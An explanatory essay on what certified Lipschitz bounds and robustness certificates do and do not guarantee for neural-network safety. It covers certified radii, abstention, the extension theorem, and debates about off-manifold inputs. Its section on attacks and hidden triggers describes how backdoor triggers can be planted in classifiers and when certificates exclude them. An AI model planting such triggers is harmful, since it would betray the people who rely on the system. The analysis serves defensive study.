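# What certified global Lipschitz and robustness bounds imply for AI safety

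## What does a global bound on sensitivity say?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image, and computes another list, such as one score for each class the image might belong to. A global Lipschitz bound is a proof that changing any input by a given amount changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

Interest in such proofs grew out of a security problem, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces to two groups who independently found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier err. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example when people cannot tell it from the original. Many defences followed, but most were supported only by tests against known attacks, and better attacks kept defeating them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama,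 2018) notes that many of the defences accepted at one leading 2018 conference were broken soon afterwards. A proof is attractive for AI safety because it does not depend on which attacks anyone has thought of, though its value depends on what exactly it proves.

### Distance and sensitivity

A norm assigns a length to a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm squares each number, adds the squares and takes the square root, so a change of 3 in one colour value and 4 in another has length 5. The distance between two inputs is the norm of their difference, written ‖x − x′‖, and a norm ball is the set of inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Distances below are Euclidean unless the text names another norm, such as the maximum norm, which counts only the largest single change.

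The Lipschitz constant of a network F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) defines the global Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and describes it as worst-case sensitivity. One steep spot anywhere in the input space is enough to make it large.

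A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on this constant. If the constant is 3, then 3, 50 and a million are all valid bounds, but smaller bounds are more useful. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for every network. In practice people therefore work with bounds, and a large bound may mean that the network is sensitive or only that the proof is crude.

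The constant above is global because it covers all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs inside a norm ball around one input. It never exceeds the global constant and may be far smaller, but it must be computed again for each input, while a global bound is computed once. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) timed both approaches on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Checking all the images took 0.4 seconds with a global bound and 5.8 seconds with an earlier method that uses local bounds.

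### From margin to certified radius

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the gap between that score and the second highest. The margin and a Lipschitz bound together give the certified radius, a distance from the input within which the predicted class provably cannot change.

Let c be the predicted class and j any other class, and move the input by a distance d. The score of c changes by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b. In the worst case c loses and j gains, so the gap between them shrinks by |a| + |b|. The bound limits how large this sum can be. The whole list of score changes has length at most L·d, and a and b are two entries in that list, so

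a² + b² ≤ (L·d)².

Under this limit the sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two changes are equal in size, each L·d/√2, which makes the sum √2·L·d. (In general, (|a| + |b|)² is never more than 2(a² + b²).) The margin left after the move is therefore at least the old margin minus √2·L·d. As long as that remains positive, no rival can overtake c. Solving for d gives

certified radius = margin / (L√2).

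Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the result in this form. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a version for other norms. Under the maximum norm, for instance, the divisor becomes 2L, because two scores can each move by the full L·d.

Suppose the margin at some image is 1.2 and the network has a bound of L = 1. The certified radius is then 1.2/1.414, or about 0.85. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, stored here on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so this radius covers a change of three steps in every value at once. With the same margin and L = 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.00085. Changing a single colour value by one step already moves the image by 0.0039, so no two different stored images lie that close together. The guarantee is still true, but the bound is vacuous, meaning it is too large to rule out any output change at input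 distances that matter.

The same arithmetic shows why a large margin alone is no evidence of stability. Brau and colleagues plot the scores around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

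Where do bounds come from? A network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair stretches them by at most 6, and so the product of the layers' constants is a bound for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector; for the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, it is 1. Ten layers with constants of 2 already give a bound of 1,024. The product can be far too pessimistic, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. If one layer doubles widths and halves heights, and the next halves widths and doubles heights, the two together leave every distance unchanged, yet the product rule gives 4. On a small image classifier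 with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the bound at about 40 times the actual constant. When they trained the same design to keep its bound low relative to its margins, the excess shrank to a factor of about 1.4. The alternative is to build every layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, for example from matrices that only rotate or reflect. The result is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose bound holds by construction before training begins, and this is the most common design in the field. (Bounds for large models of the usual kind are another matter, and mostly a discouraging one.)

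### Why a classifier must sometimes give no answer

The certificate applies at every input, but the radius varies, and at some inputs it is zero. If a classifier gives different answers at two inputs, its answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Near that point, there are inputs arbitrarily close together with different classes. So a classifier that gives more than one answer cannot keep its class constant within a fixed positive distance of every input. The Lipschitz bound can still hold everywhere because it applies to the scores, which change gradually even where the class changes abruptly.

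A guarantee about classes that covers all inputs must therefore use a weaker condition. Leino and colleagues weaken it by adding an extra output, ⊥, which means "abstain". They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, not counting pairs in which either input gets ⊥. Such a classifier must abstain in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes.

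Building such a classifier takes one extra line of computation. In the simpler form that Brau and colleagues give, the score for ⊥ is the runner-up's score plus L√2·ε. If that exceeds the top score, the margin is too small to certify a radius of ε, and the output is ⊥. Any other answer has a certified radius of at least ε. In the example above, with margin 1.2 and L = 1, the network answers at ε = 0.5, where the added term is 0.71, and abstains at ε = 1, where the term is 1.41 and exceeds the margin.

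Leino and colleagues set the abstain score for distance ε/2 to get the global property at distance ε. If two inputs no more than ε apart received different classes, the underlying network would have to put their midpoint in both classes, because it lies within ε/2 of each input, and this is impossible.

In principle, a single global constant can certify as much as local constants fitted to each input. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points that one classifier can certify with local constants, some other classifier makes the same predictions and certifies the same points with one global constant. Their construction makes the score grow evenly with distance from the boundary between classes, so the slope is the same everywhere. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it.

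"Global robustness" has no settled meaning, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out, so readers should check which definition a claim uses. Several groups use the network's own confidence where Leino and colleagues use ⊥. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires the class to stay the same only around inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which this holds. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise requires every neighbour of a high-confidence input to get the same class as that input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) relaxes this further by counting a violation only when two close inputs get different classes, both with high confidence. This is nearly the abstain definition, with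 low confidence in place of ⊥. In all of these versions, the guarantee covers every input only because the definition exempts inputs near a decision boundary.

### Certified robust accuracy

A network that answers ⊥ to everything is globally robust at any distance. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

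The usual radius for small images is 36/255, or about 0.14, which is the distance produced by changing 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by one step each. Leino and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one of their own at this radius. The ordinary network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but only 31.9% under attack, and its certified robust accuracy was zero. Theirs scored 77.0% on unaltered images, 69.2% under attack and 58.4% certified. The share of test images their network handles robustly lies between 58.4% and 69.2%, because an attack can miss a damaging change and a loose bound can fail to certify a robust image.

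These figures have risen a good deal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, using a much larger 1-Lipschitz network trained partly on synthetic images. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, its best figures are 57.0% and 41.2%, and a separate network trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

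A global bound holds for every input, but certified robust accuracy is measured on a test set. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a useful certified radius, and it is a good estimate for new data only to the extent that the new data resemble the test set.

### Stable, correct and safe

The derivation of the certified radius does not use the true class, so the certificate establishes only that the output is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a network that is confidently wrong at an input remains wrong throughout the certified ball. Stability alone is easy to achieve. A network that assigns the same scores to every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius, but it cannot distinguish between classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that their training method tends towards such constant functions when the user demands too large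 a radius.

Whether an output is correct depends on the world as well as the network. On a test set, people supply the right answers, so we can count how many outputs match them. New inputs in deployment come without right answers, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close to certifying that the network's outputs for them are correct.

Whether the system is safe depends on what happens as a result of the output. Suppose a car uses a network to read road signs. The network may label a stop sign correctly, with a large certified radius, and the car may still brake too late, or stop for a sign on the back of a lorry. Conversely, the network may mistake one advertisement for another without harming anyone. To argue that the car is safe, someone has to specify precisely which behaviour is acceptable and connect the network's scores to that specification. The specification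 would also have to cover what the car does at full speed when the network outputs ⊥.

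## Which behaviours does a proven bound exclude?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's outputs at two inputs can differ, but it doesn't limit either output on its own. Suppose an engineer adds 1,000 to the score of one class at every input. The differences between outputs at different inputs stay the same, so the Lipschitz constant does too, yet the network now chooses that class for every input where it used to trail by less than 1,000. The bound can only rule out combinations of inputs and outputs, such as two outputs that differ by more than the bound times the distance between their inputs.

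### Rescaling the scores

The value of a network's Lipschitz constant L does not, on its own, exclude any decision. Every network made of the usual feed-forward layers has a finite L, even if nobody knows it. Dividing all of the network's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every decision the same, because the highest score is still the highest. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) uses this to answer the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are weaker classifiers, because the rescaled network has the same accuracy and robustness to attack as the original.

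The certified radius does not change either, because the division shrinks the margin and L by the same factor. The network in the earlier example had L = 1,000 and a margin of 1.2. After the division it has L = 1 and a margin of 0.0012, and its radius is still about 0.00085. The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to L, so a claim that a classifier is 1-Lipschitz means little without its margins.

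High reported confidence does not imply a large margin. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, and designers can first multiply the scores by a fixed number, the temperature parameter. Take a two-class network with a single score whose sign determines the class. A score of 0.01 multiplied by 1,000 becomes 10, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 0.99995. The network's original score can therefore have L = 1 while the network reports near-certainty for an input only 0.01 away from one where the score is 0 and the reported probability is 0.5. Béthune and colleagues point out that tuning the temperature parameter during training has the same effect as tuning L.

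Ordinary training also changes L for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. The standard training loss keeps falling as the scores grow, even when every decision is already right. Béthune and colleagues prove that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as this loss approaches zero. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

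The argument fails when the output has its own unit. If a network outputs a steering angle in degrees, dividing by L changes the angle and therefore how the car drives. A bound of 2 degrees per unit of distance then rules out a difference of 10 degrees between any two images less than 5 apart, and applying it doesn't require a margin. Béthune and colleagues accept that a fixed L restricts what a network can compute for such tasks. For classifiers, and for any system that acts on which score is highest, L has to be interpreted together with the margin.

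### The extension theorem

Suppose someone lists some inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, and writes next to each one the score y₁, y₂, and so on that a function should give there. Can a function with Lipschitz constant at most L produce the whole list? It cannot if two of the scores differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. The mathematicians Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney proved that this is the only obstacle. If every pair on the list satisfies

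|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where d is the distance, then some function gives exactly these scores at these inputs and obeys the bound L everywhere else. The theorem even comes with a formula for one:

f(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ)).

Each listed input contributes a cone that starts at height yᵢ and rises with slope L in all directions, and f follows the lowest cone at each point. (For an infinite list, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.)

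The formula is easy to check. At a listed input xₖ, the k-th term is yₖ + 0. Every other term is yᵢ + L · d(xₖ, xᵢ), which is at least yₖ because the pair satisfies the condition. The minimum is therefore yₖ, as required. For the bound, take any two inputs x and x′, and let i be the term that gives the minimum at x′. Then

f(x) ≤ yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ + L · d(x′, xᵢ) + L · d(x, x′) = f(x′) + L · d(x, x′).

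The middle step uses the triangle inequality: d(x, xᵢ) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, xᵢ). Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two values differ by at most L · d(x, x′). The proof relies on no other property of the distance, so it holds for any distance that obeys this inequality, including edit distance between texts.

A bound therefore excludes only pairs of answers that differ by more than it allows for the distance between their inputs. A list of a million answers is compatible with the bound if every pair on it is. A pattern such as "the network gives the wrong answer whenever a certain person is in the picture" contradicts the bound only if it includes a right and a wrong answer whose inputs are too close together. A model that someone trained to do harm can meet the bound as well as any other.

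The theorem also uses test results to bound the score at an untested input. If the score at a tested input is 0.5 and L = 1, then the score at an untested input 0.3 away lies between 0.2 and 0.8. It must be positive, so the decision is the same. At a distance of 0.6, the score lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the decision could differ. With many tested inputs, the lowest possible score at x is the largest of the values yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ), and the highest is the minimum in the formula above. Functions that obey the bound reach both ends of this range, so the same tests and the same L cannot give a narrower one.

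If a network has K scores, applying the formula to each one separately gives a function whose constant can be as large as L√K, because the squared changes in the K scores, each up to (L·d)², add up. When both distances are Euclidean, a stronger result, Kirszbraun's theorem, avoids this increase. Any list of score vectors that satisfies the condition for every pair then extends to all inputs with the same L.

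These theorems are about functions in general, and a neural network might be unable to compute some of them. That possibility offers little reassurance for a single score, because Brau and colleagues report proofs that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as one likes on a bounded set of inputs. One proof, under a different norm, covers networks with an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups. A later one covers networks that use ReLU and add each layer's input back to its output. They know of no such result for several scores at once. The bound therefore does not rule out a bad function for a single score, though these proofs do not show that ordinary training would produce one.

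### How close can opposite decisions lie?

The network holds a decision with strength m if the single score f is at least m, or at most −m for the opposite decision. Two opposite decisions of strength m have scores that differ by at least 2m, so the bound excludes them when their inputs are less than 2m/L apart. By the extension theorem, the bound allows them at any distance of 2m/L or more.

This agrees with the certified radius. When a single score decides, it has to fall from m to 0 before the decision changes, so the radius is m/L. The √2 in the earlier formula came from two separate scores moving in opposite directions. Two inputs with opposite decisions must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii, because otherwise some point would lie in both balls and would have to receive both decisions. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet,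 2004) builds a theory of classification on this relation. It interprets 1/L as the margin between the classes, measured in input distance, and includes the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest known example, as a special case.

A separation of 2m/L leaves a great deal of freedom when inputs have many dimensions. Consider images the size of those in CIFAR-10 whose 3,072 colour values are all either 0 or 1. There are 2³⁰⁷² of them, more than 10⁹²⁴, and any two differ by 1 in at least one value, so they are at least 1 apart. With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the required separation 2m/L is also 1. If a coin toss assigned one of two decisions to each image, some 1-Lipschitz function would match every toss with a certified radius of 0.5 at each image. This radius is more than three times the usual 36/255.

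Béthune and colleagues study the same freedom in general form, for a classifier that decides only where the score has size at least m and abstains elsewhere. They examine its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs whose decisions can be set in every possible combination. This number is infinite if no minimum score size is required, but finite for any m above zero, so with enough training examples the classifier must do about as well on new data as on its training data. However, the number they derive grows like (1/m)ⁿ for inputs with n values, so when n is in the thousands, the classifier may need more examples than anyone could collect.

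They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz bound does not restrict the shape of the border between two classes. For any two regions that do not touch, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies every point in them correctly. One such function is the distance to the border, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on a border shaped like a jagged snowflake curve, close to a fractal.

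In their most instructive experiment, they took CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained a 1-Lipschitz network with only three layers. The network gave the random label for 99.8% of the training images. For 91% of the training images, it gave that label with a certified radius of at least 36/255, which is a customary size. These certificates were sound, although the answers they certified were meaningless. On new images, the network's accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing.

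Such radii are possible with random labels because the photographs lie far apart. A classifier can keep its decision constant around each image out to about half the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the labels make sense. The training loss mattered more than the labels did. With a loss that does not aim for large margins, accuracy on the training images was 99.9%, but only 38% of them had a radius of 36/255.

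### A safe and an unsafe response

Suppose a factory robot has a camera, and a network turns each 32 by 32 pixel image into one score. The arm stops if the score is positive and moves if it is negative. The network has a proven Lipschitz bound of L = 1. In image A, a worker in a dark jacket stands next to the arm, the score is 0.5, and the arm stops. Image B shows the same worker in the same place in a slightly lighter jacket, so stopping is again the only safe response.

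Does the bound exclude a score of −0.5 at B? The jacket fills 12 by 12 pixels, or 432 colour values, and each value differs by 0.1 between the images. The distance is √(432 · 0.01), or about 2.08. The two scores differ by 1, which is less than L times the distance, so the bound permits the pair. The function from the theorem is

f(x) = min(0.5 + d(x, A), −0.5 + d(x, B)).

At A the two terms are 0.5 and 1.58, so the arm stops. At B they are 2.58 and −0.5, so it moves. The dangerous response has a certificate of its own, with a radius of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 colour values of B by two steps each would not make the arm stop. (A person would call the change of jacket trivial, although the distance is large.)

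The bound guarantees that the score stays positive, and the arm stops, for any image within a distance of 0.5 of A. At a distance of 0.8 the score can fall to −0.3, which is enough to start the arm. The designers can extend the guarantee to any image closer than 1 to A by letting the arm move only when the score is −0.5 or lower, but the arm will then stand still more often.

For the bound to cover the lighter jacket as well, m/L would have to exceed 1.04, more than seven times the usual radius of 36/255. Dividing the scores by a constant would not help, because it reduces m and L by the same factor. Only a differently trained network could reach that ratio, and it would have to do so on every relevant image of a worker.

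### Attacks and hidden triggers

The guarantee holds for every input within the certified radius, however that input was produced. It holds even if an attacker knows all the weights, has unlimited computing power and uses an unpublished method. It also covers sensor noise, alone or combined with an attack, as long as the total change stays within the radius. Testing with attacks can prove that a network is fragile at an input, but not that it is robust there, because a different attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

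The difference between a proven bound and testing is greatest for hidden triggers, also called backdoors. Whoever trains a network can make it behave normally until a certain pattern appears in the input, and then give an answer chosen in advance. Suppose the pattern is a secret code in the last binary digits of 128 particular colour values. Writing the code into an image changes each of these values by at most one step of 1/255, so the image moves by at most √128/255, or about 0.044, which is too little for anyone to see. A random setting of those digits matches the code with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹, so a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss it. But if the network has a certified radius above √128/255 at some image, writing the code into that image cannot change the decision, and whoever checks the bound does not need to know the code or suspect that it exists.

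*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing may be unable to reveal triggers of this sort. This is compatible with the certificate, because certifying a network does not require detecting tampering. The certificate's proof is "white-box", meaning it starts from the weights, and it limits the effect of every small change to the input, whether that effect was planted or accidental. A network with a working small trigger is sensitive at the inputs where the trigger works, so a sound calculation must return a small radius there. An ordinary, honestly trained network usually gets a small radius too. If no practical method can tell a tampered network from an honest one of the same type, a practical certifier cannot approve only the honest one, so it has to refuse both. The buyer therefore cannot tell from a refusal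 whether the network was tampered with.

Calculating the bound does not require knowing the training data or the supplier's intentions. A buyer who distrusts the supplier can therefore still rely on the certificate if they calculate the bound from the delivered weights or check the supplier's proof.

Triggers larger than the certified radius remain possible. A sticker that covers 4 by 4 pixels and changes each of their 48 colour values by 0.5 moves the image by about 3.5, which is about 25 times the usual radius. A trigger can also work on images whose certified radius is small or zero, even if most test images have a large one. The extension theorem also allows a planted answer at a single image, provided that the image is far enough from those with the normal answer. The network in the random-label experiment contains thousands of such arbitrary answers, each with a certificate.

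### Certified and wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a sharper criticism in *Position*, arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Researchers often describe the certified radius as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This assumes that the input is genuine and the prediction is right. In deployment nobody knows either, and the radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class. If an attacker has already altered the image, that different class may be the right one, and the certificate then applies to the attacker's result. They state as a theorem that a certificate may belong to a right or a wrong prediction, so its existence does not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the input. Their example is again the constant classifier, which earns a certificate at every input.

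The theorem is correct, and part of it is the familiar point that a stable answer can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues add the case of a manipulated input, but their conclusion that a certificate carries no inherent security is too strong. A certificate cannot show whether an attack took place, but it proves that no attack below a stated size changed the decision. Suppose the network receives an image with a certified radius of 0.4. If an attacker moved the image by less than 0.4, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same class, so the attack did not change the class. An attack that did change the class must therefore have moved the image by at least 0.4. If the original also had a certified radius of 0.3 for its own class, the attacker had to move it by at least 0.7, because the two balls cannot overlap.

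Cullen and colleagues grant this for an attacker whose changes are known to stay within the certified distance. The disagreement is about how often a defender knows such a limit. Where physics or the system's design enforces one, for example because the only disturbance is sensor noise of known strength, the certificate answers the defender's question. It is much less useful against someone who can submit any image, because nothing limits their changes.

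They also say that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for a user. This seems backwards for Lipschitz bounds, because a certificate rules out specific behaviours, while its absence may mean only that the bound is loose.

They also object that certificates help attackers by showing them the radius within which they need not search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is hard to achieve with a global bound, because the radius is the margin divided by a fixed number, so anyone who sees the scores can already rank inputs by their radius. Hiding the certificate would help only if the operator hid the scores too. In either case, knowing the radius does not help with an attack inside it.

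Cullen and colleagues' concern about presentation is harder to dismiss. They expect that words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and they call the likely result security theatre. They argue that this false confidence can outweigh the small security gain from a certificate. Whether users do react this way is an empirical question, and they ask for research on it. The published figures do little to prevent the mistake, because a wrong prediction lowers certified robust accuracy by the same amount whether its certified radius is large or zero.

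Béthune and colleagues propose a measure that averages the radii over a test set but counts the radius of a wrong prediction as negative. Suppose a two-class network gets eight of ten images right with a radius of 0.3 each, and two wrong with a radius of 0.6 each. The plain average is 0.36, while their measure gives (8 · 0.3 − 2 · 0.6)/10 = 0.12. But the measure cannot replace accuracy. They prove that a classifier that maximises it can be wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that never overlap, because large radii on some inputs can offset errors on others.

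A stable error is harder to catch in operation than an unstable one. Engineers often guard against mistakes by repeating a measurement, for instance by classifying several frames of a video and taking a vote. If an error depends on a quirk of the first frame, the next frames may correct it. But if the wrong prediction has a certified radius of 0.5 and the following frames all lie within 0.5 of the first, they all receive the same wrong class, and the vote doesn't catch the error. A useful cross-check must not share the error, so it could be another kind of sensor or a person who looks at the scene.

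## Does it matter that the bound covers inputs that never occur?

A global bound holds for every list of numbers of the right length. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these lists include about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible image files, nearly all of which look like random static. The CIFAR-10 dataset has only 60,000 photographs. The bound also covers lists that no image file can hold, with colour values of −40 or a million. Because the Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the classifier's steepest slope anywhere, inputs that no camera will ever produce can shrink the certified radius of every photograph.

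### How much of the input space do real data fill?

Researchers often picture natural data as lying on or near a manifold, which is a set that looks flat up close. A curve is a 1-dimensional manifold and a surface is a 2-dimensional one, even when the space around them has thousands of dimensions. For example, photographs of a mug on a bare table might vary only with the camera's position (three numbers), its orientation (three more) and the brightness of the lamp. They form a 7-dimensional manifold in the 3,072-dimensional space of colour values. Everything else is off-manifold, from pure noise to a photograph of the mug overlaid with a faint pattern that no camera would record. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. Here it is 3,072 − 7 = 3,065.

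The dimension of the manifold of natural photographs can only be estimated, because nobody has a description of the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives two estimates for the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class. The first is the participation ratio, which divides the square of the images' total variance by the sum of the squared variances in each direction. It equals 1 if the images vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. For these photographs it is about 10. The second estimate, based on the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, is about 20.

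Both figures may be too low. The participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which images vary only slightly. For example, two directions with variances of 9 and 1 have a ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2. The neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless there are extremely many samples. But even if the true dimension were 200, more than 90% of the directions would lead off the manifold.

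### A steep stretch in an empty gap

Suppose a network has a single input x and a single score, whose sign determines the class. Real inputs always lie either between 0 and 5 or between 6 and 10. The score is x − 2 up to x = 5.4, so the class changes at x = 2. The score then rises with slope 1,000 between 5.4 and 5.5, and with slope 1 after that.

At x = 3.5 the score is 1.5, and the class stays the same under any change smaller than 1.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius would also be 1.5. The steep stretch raises the global constant to 1,000, so the radius drops to 0.0015, even though the network's output is unchanged within 1.9 of this input. At x = 7 the radius shrinks by a smaller factor, from 5 to about 0.1, because the steep stretch also raises the score there from 5 to 104.9.

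Removing such a stretch would not lower the training loss, which depends only on the scores at training inputs. The same can happen in many dimensions, with the gradient in place of the slope. Brau and colleagues point out that the largest gradient of the gap between two class scores, over the whole input space, limits how fast that gap can close.

### The argument that off-manifold inputs are irrelevant

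If no input ever falls in the gap, the steep stretch cannot cause an accident. A claim that left out the gap would then be just as good for safety, and a thousand times stronger at x = 3.5. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about attacks. It splits the expected loss under attack into two parts, one from altered inputs that stay near the manifold of their class and one from those that end up far from it. The second part is at most ρ times the largest possible loss, and the paper treats ρ as negligible because the data source almost never produces inputs far from the manifold.

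Inputs off the data manifold matter even if they almost never occur naturally, because an attacker can start from a real input and move it off the manifold on purpose. The relevant probability is the share of successful attacks that leave the manifold, which could be as high as 1.

Ordinary faults can also take an input off the manifold. A loose cable may fill half of each frame with stripes, or sawdust may cover the lens of the factory robot's camera. If the engineers never collected such frames, their tests don't cover them, and the engineers can't predict where in the input space the frames will lie. They don't need to predict this for a global bound, because it holds for every input.

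The bound gives little protection far from the data, though. An image of random noise is at least about 16 away from any photograph of CIFAR-10 size, because each of its 3,072 colour values adds at least 1/12 to the squared distance on average. With L = 1, a score may therefore differ by 16 between the photograph and the noise, while useful margins are around 1. The network can satisfy the bound and still assign any class to the noise, with a large certified radius. For safety, the bound is mainly useful near inputs that do occur, and it applies there without anyone having to work out where those inputs lie.

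### Where do attacks land?

Most attacks on ordinary networks do leave the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on images drawn by a program, so they knew the manifold exactly. The images showed the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, rotated and stretched. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image the program could draw in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the manifold. Their classifiers were small, with five or six layers.

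Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between attack directions and the data manifold on a toy problem with two concentric circles, to which they added up to 499 extra dimensions. Between 88% and 97% of the attack directions were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. In the plane this is informative, because only about 11% of random directions would be that close. In 501 dimensions nearly every random direction would be, so the 93% they found there is not evidence that attacks tend toward the perpendicular more than random directions do. When the codimension is high, almost any change leads off the manifold. But random noise of the same size rarely fools a network, so we still need to explain why networks are so steep in some off-manifold directions.

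Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the boundary between two classes moves close to the whole image manifold early in training. It then bends slightly, forming shallow dimples that leave each training image on the correct side. In their account, steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold make this easier, because a shallow dimple is then enough to give an image a high score, and the training loss does not penalise what happens off the manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. A larger codimension leaves accuracy on new samples unchanged but makes the ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to off-manifold changes.

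If this explanation is right, the steep places lie right beside the training images, where an attacker can reach them with a tiny change. The ResNet-56 in the earlier example fits this account, since its margin vanished so close to a real photograph. In such a network, most of the steepness that ruins the global certificate might be a real weakness.

Attacks can also succeed on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues searched the images that a generator could produce and found misclassified ones, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. These were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they became rarer as the test error fell. But robustness to ordinary attacks hardly changed with the test error when the researchers varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, so a good test score was almost no evidence about errors off the manifold.

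In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues dispute the emphasis on off-manifold attacks and conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions in which photographs of a class vary most reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 12%, while attacks restricted to the 500 in which the photographs vary least reduced it to 22%. However, 500 directions are many more than the 10 or 20 in the estimates above, and a step along them may not lead to a natural photograph. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also defines on-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, so "on-manifold" has a looser meaning in these two works than in the experiment with letters. A certificate for a norm ball covers both on-manifold and off-manifold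 changes within the ball.

### Bounds near one input

The most harmless way to narrow a global claim is to require colour values between 0 and 1, because the file format imposes the same limit on attackers. This restriction does not improve a bound computed by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, but methods that track the range of values inside the network can use it to tighten theirs.

Local bounds go further and cover only a norm ball around one input. In the one-dimensional example, a network could produce the steep stretch with two ReLU units, 999 · ReLU(x − 5.4) and −999 · ReLU(x − 5.5). For every x within 1.5 of 3.5, both units receive a negative number and output zero. A program that tracks each unit's range over this ball can prove that both stay at zero, delete them and calculate a bound of 1 for the remaining network. The certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius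 and the radius that the local bound gives. Here both are 1.5, so the local bound recovers all of the certified radius that was lost because of the gap.

This calculation does not require the data to lie on a manifold. The local certificate covers every small change to the input, including off-manifold ones, so it is as good as a global certificate of the same radius against an attacker who can make only small changes. If the network is steep right beside the input, as in the dimpled-manifold account, the local constant is also large and the certificate fails, as it should.

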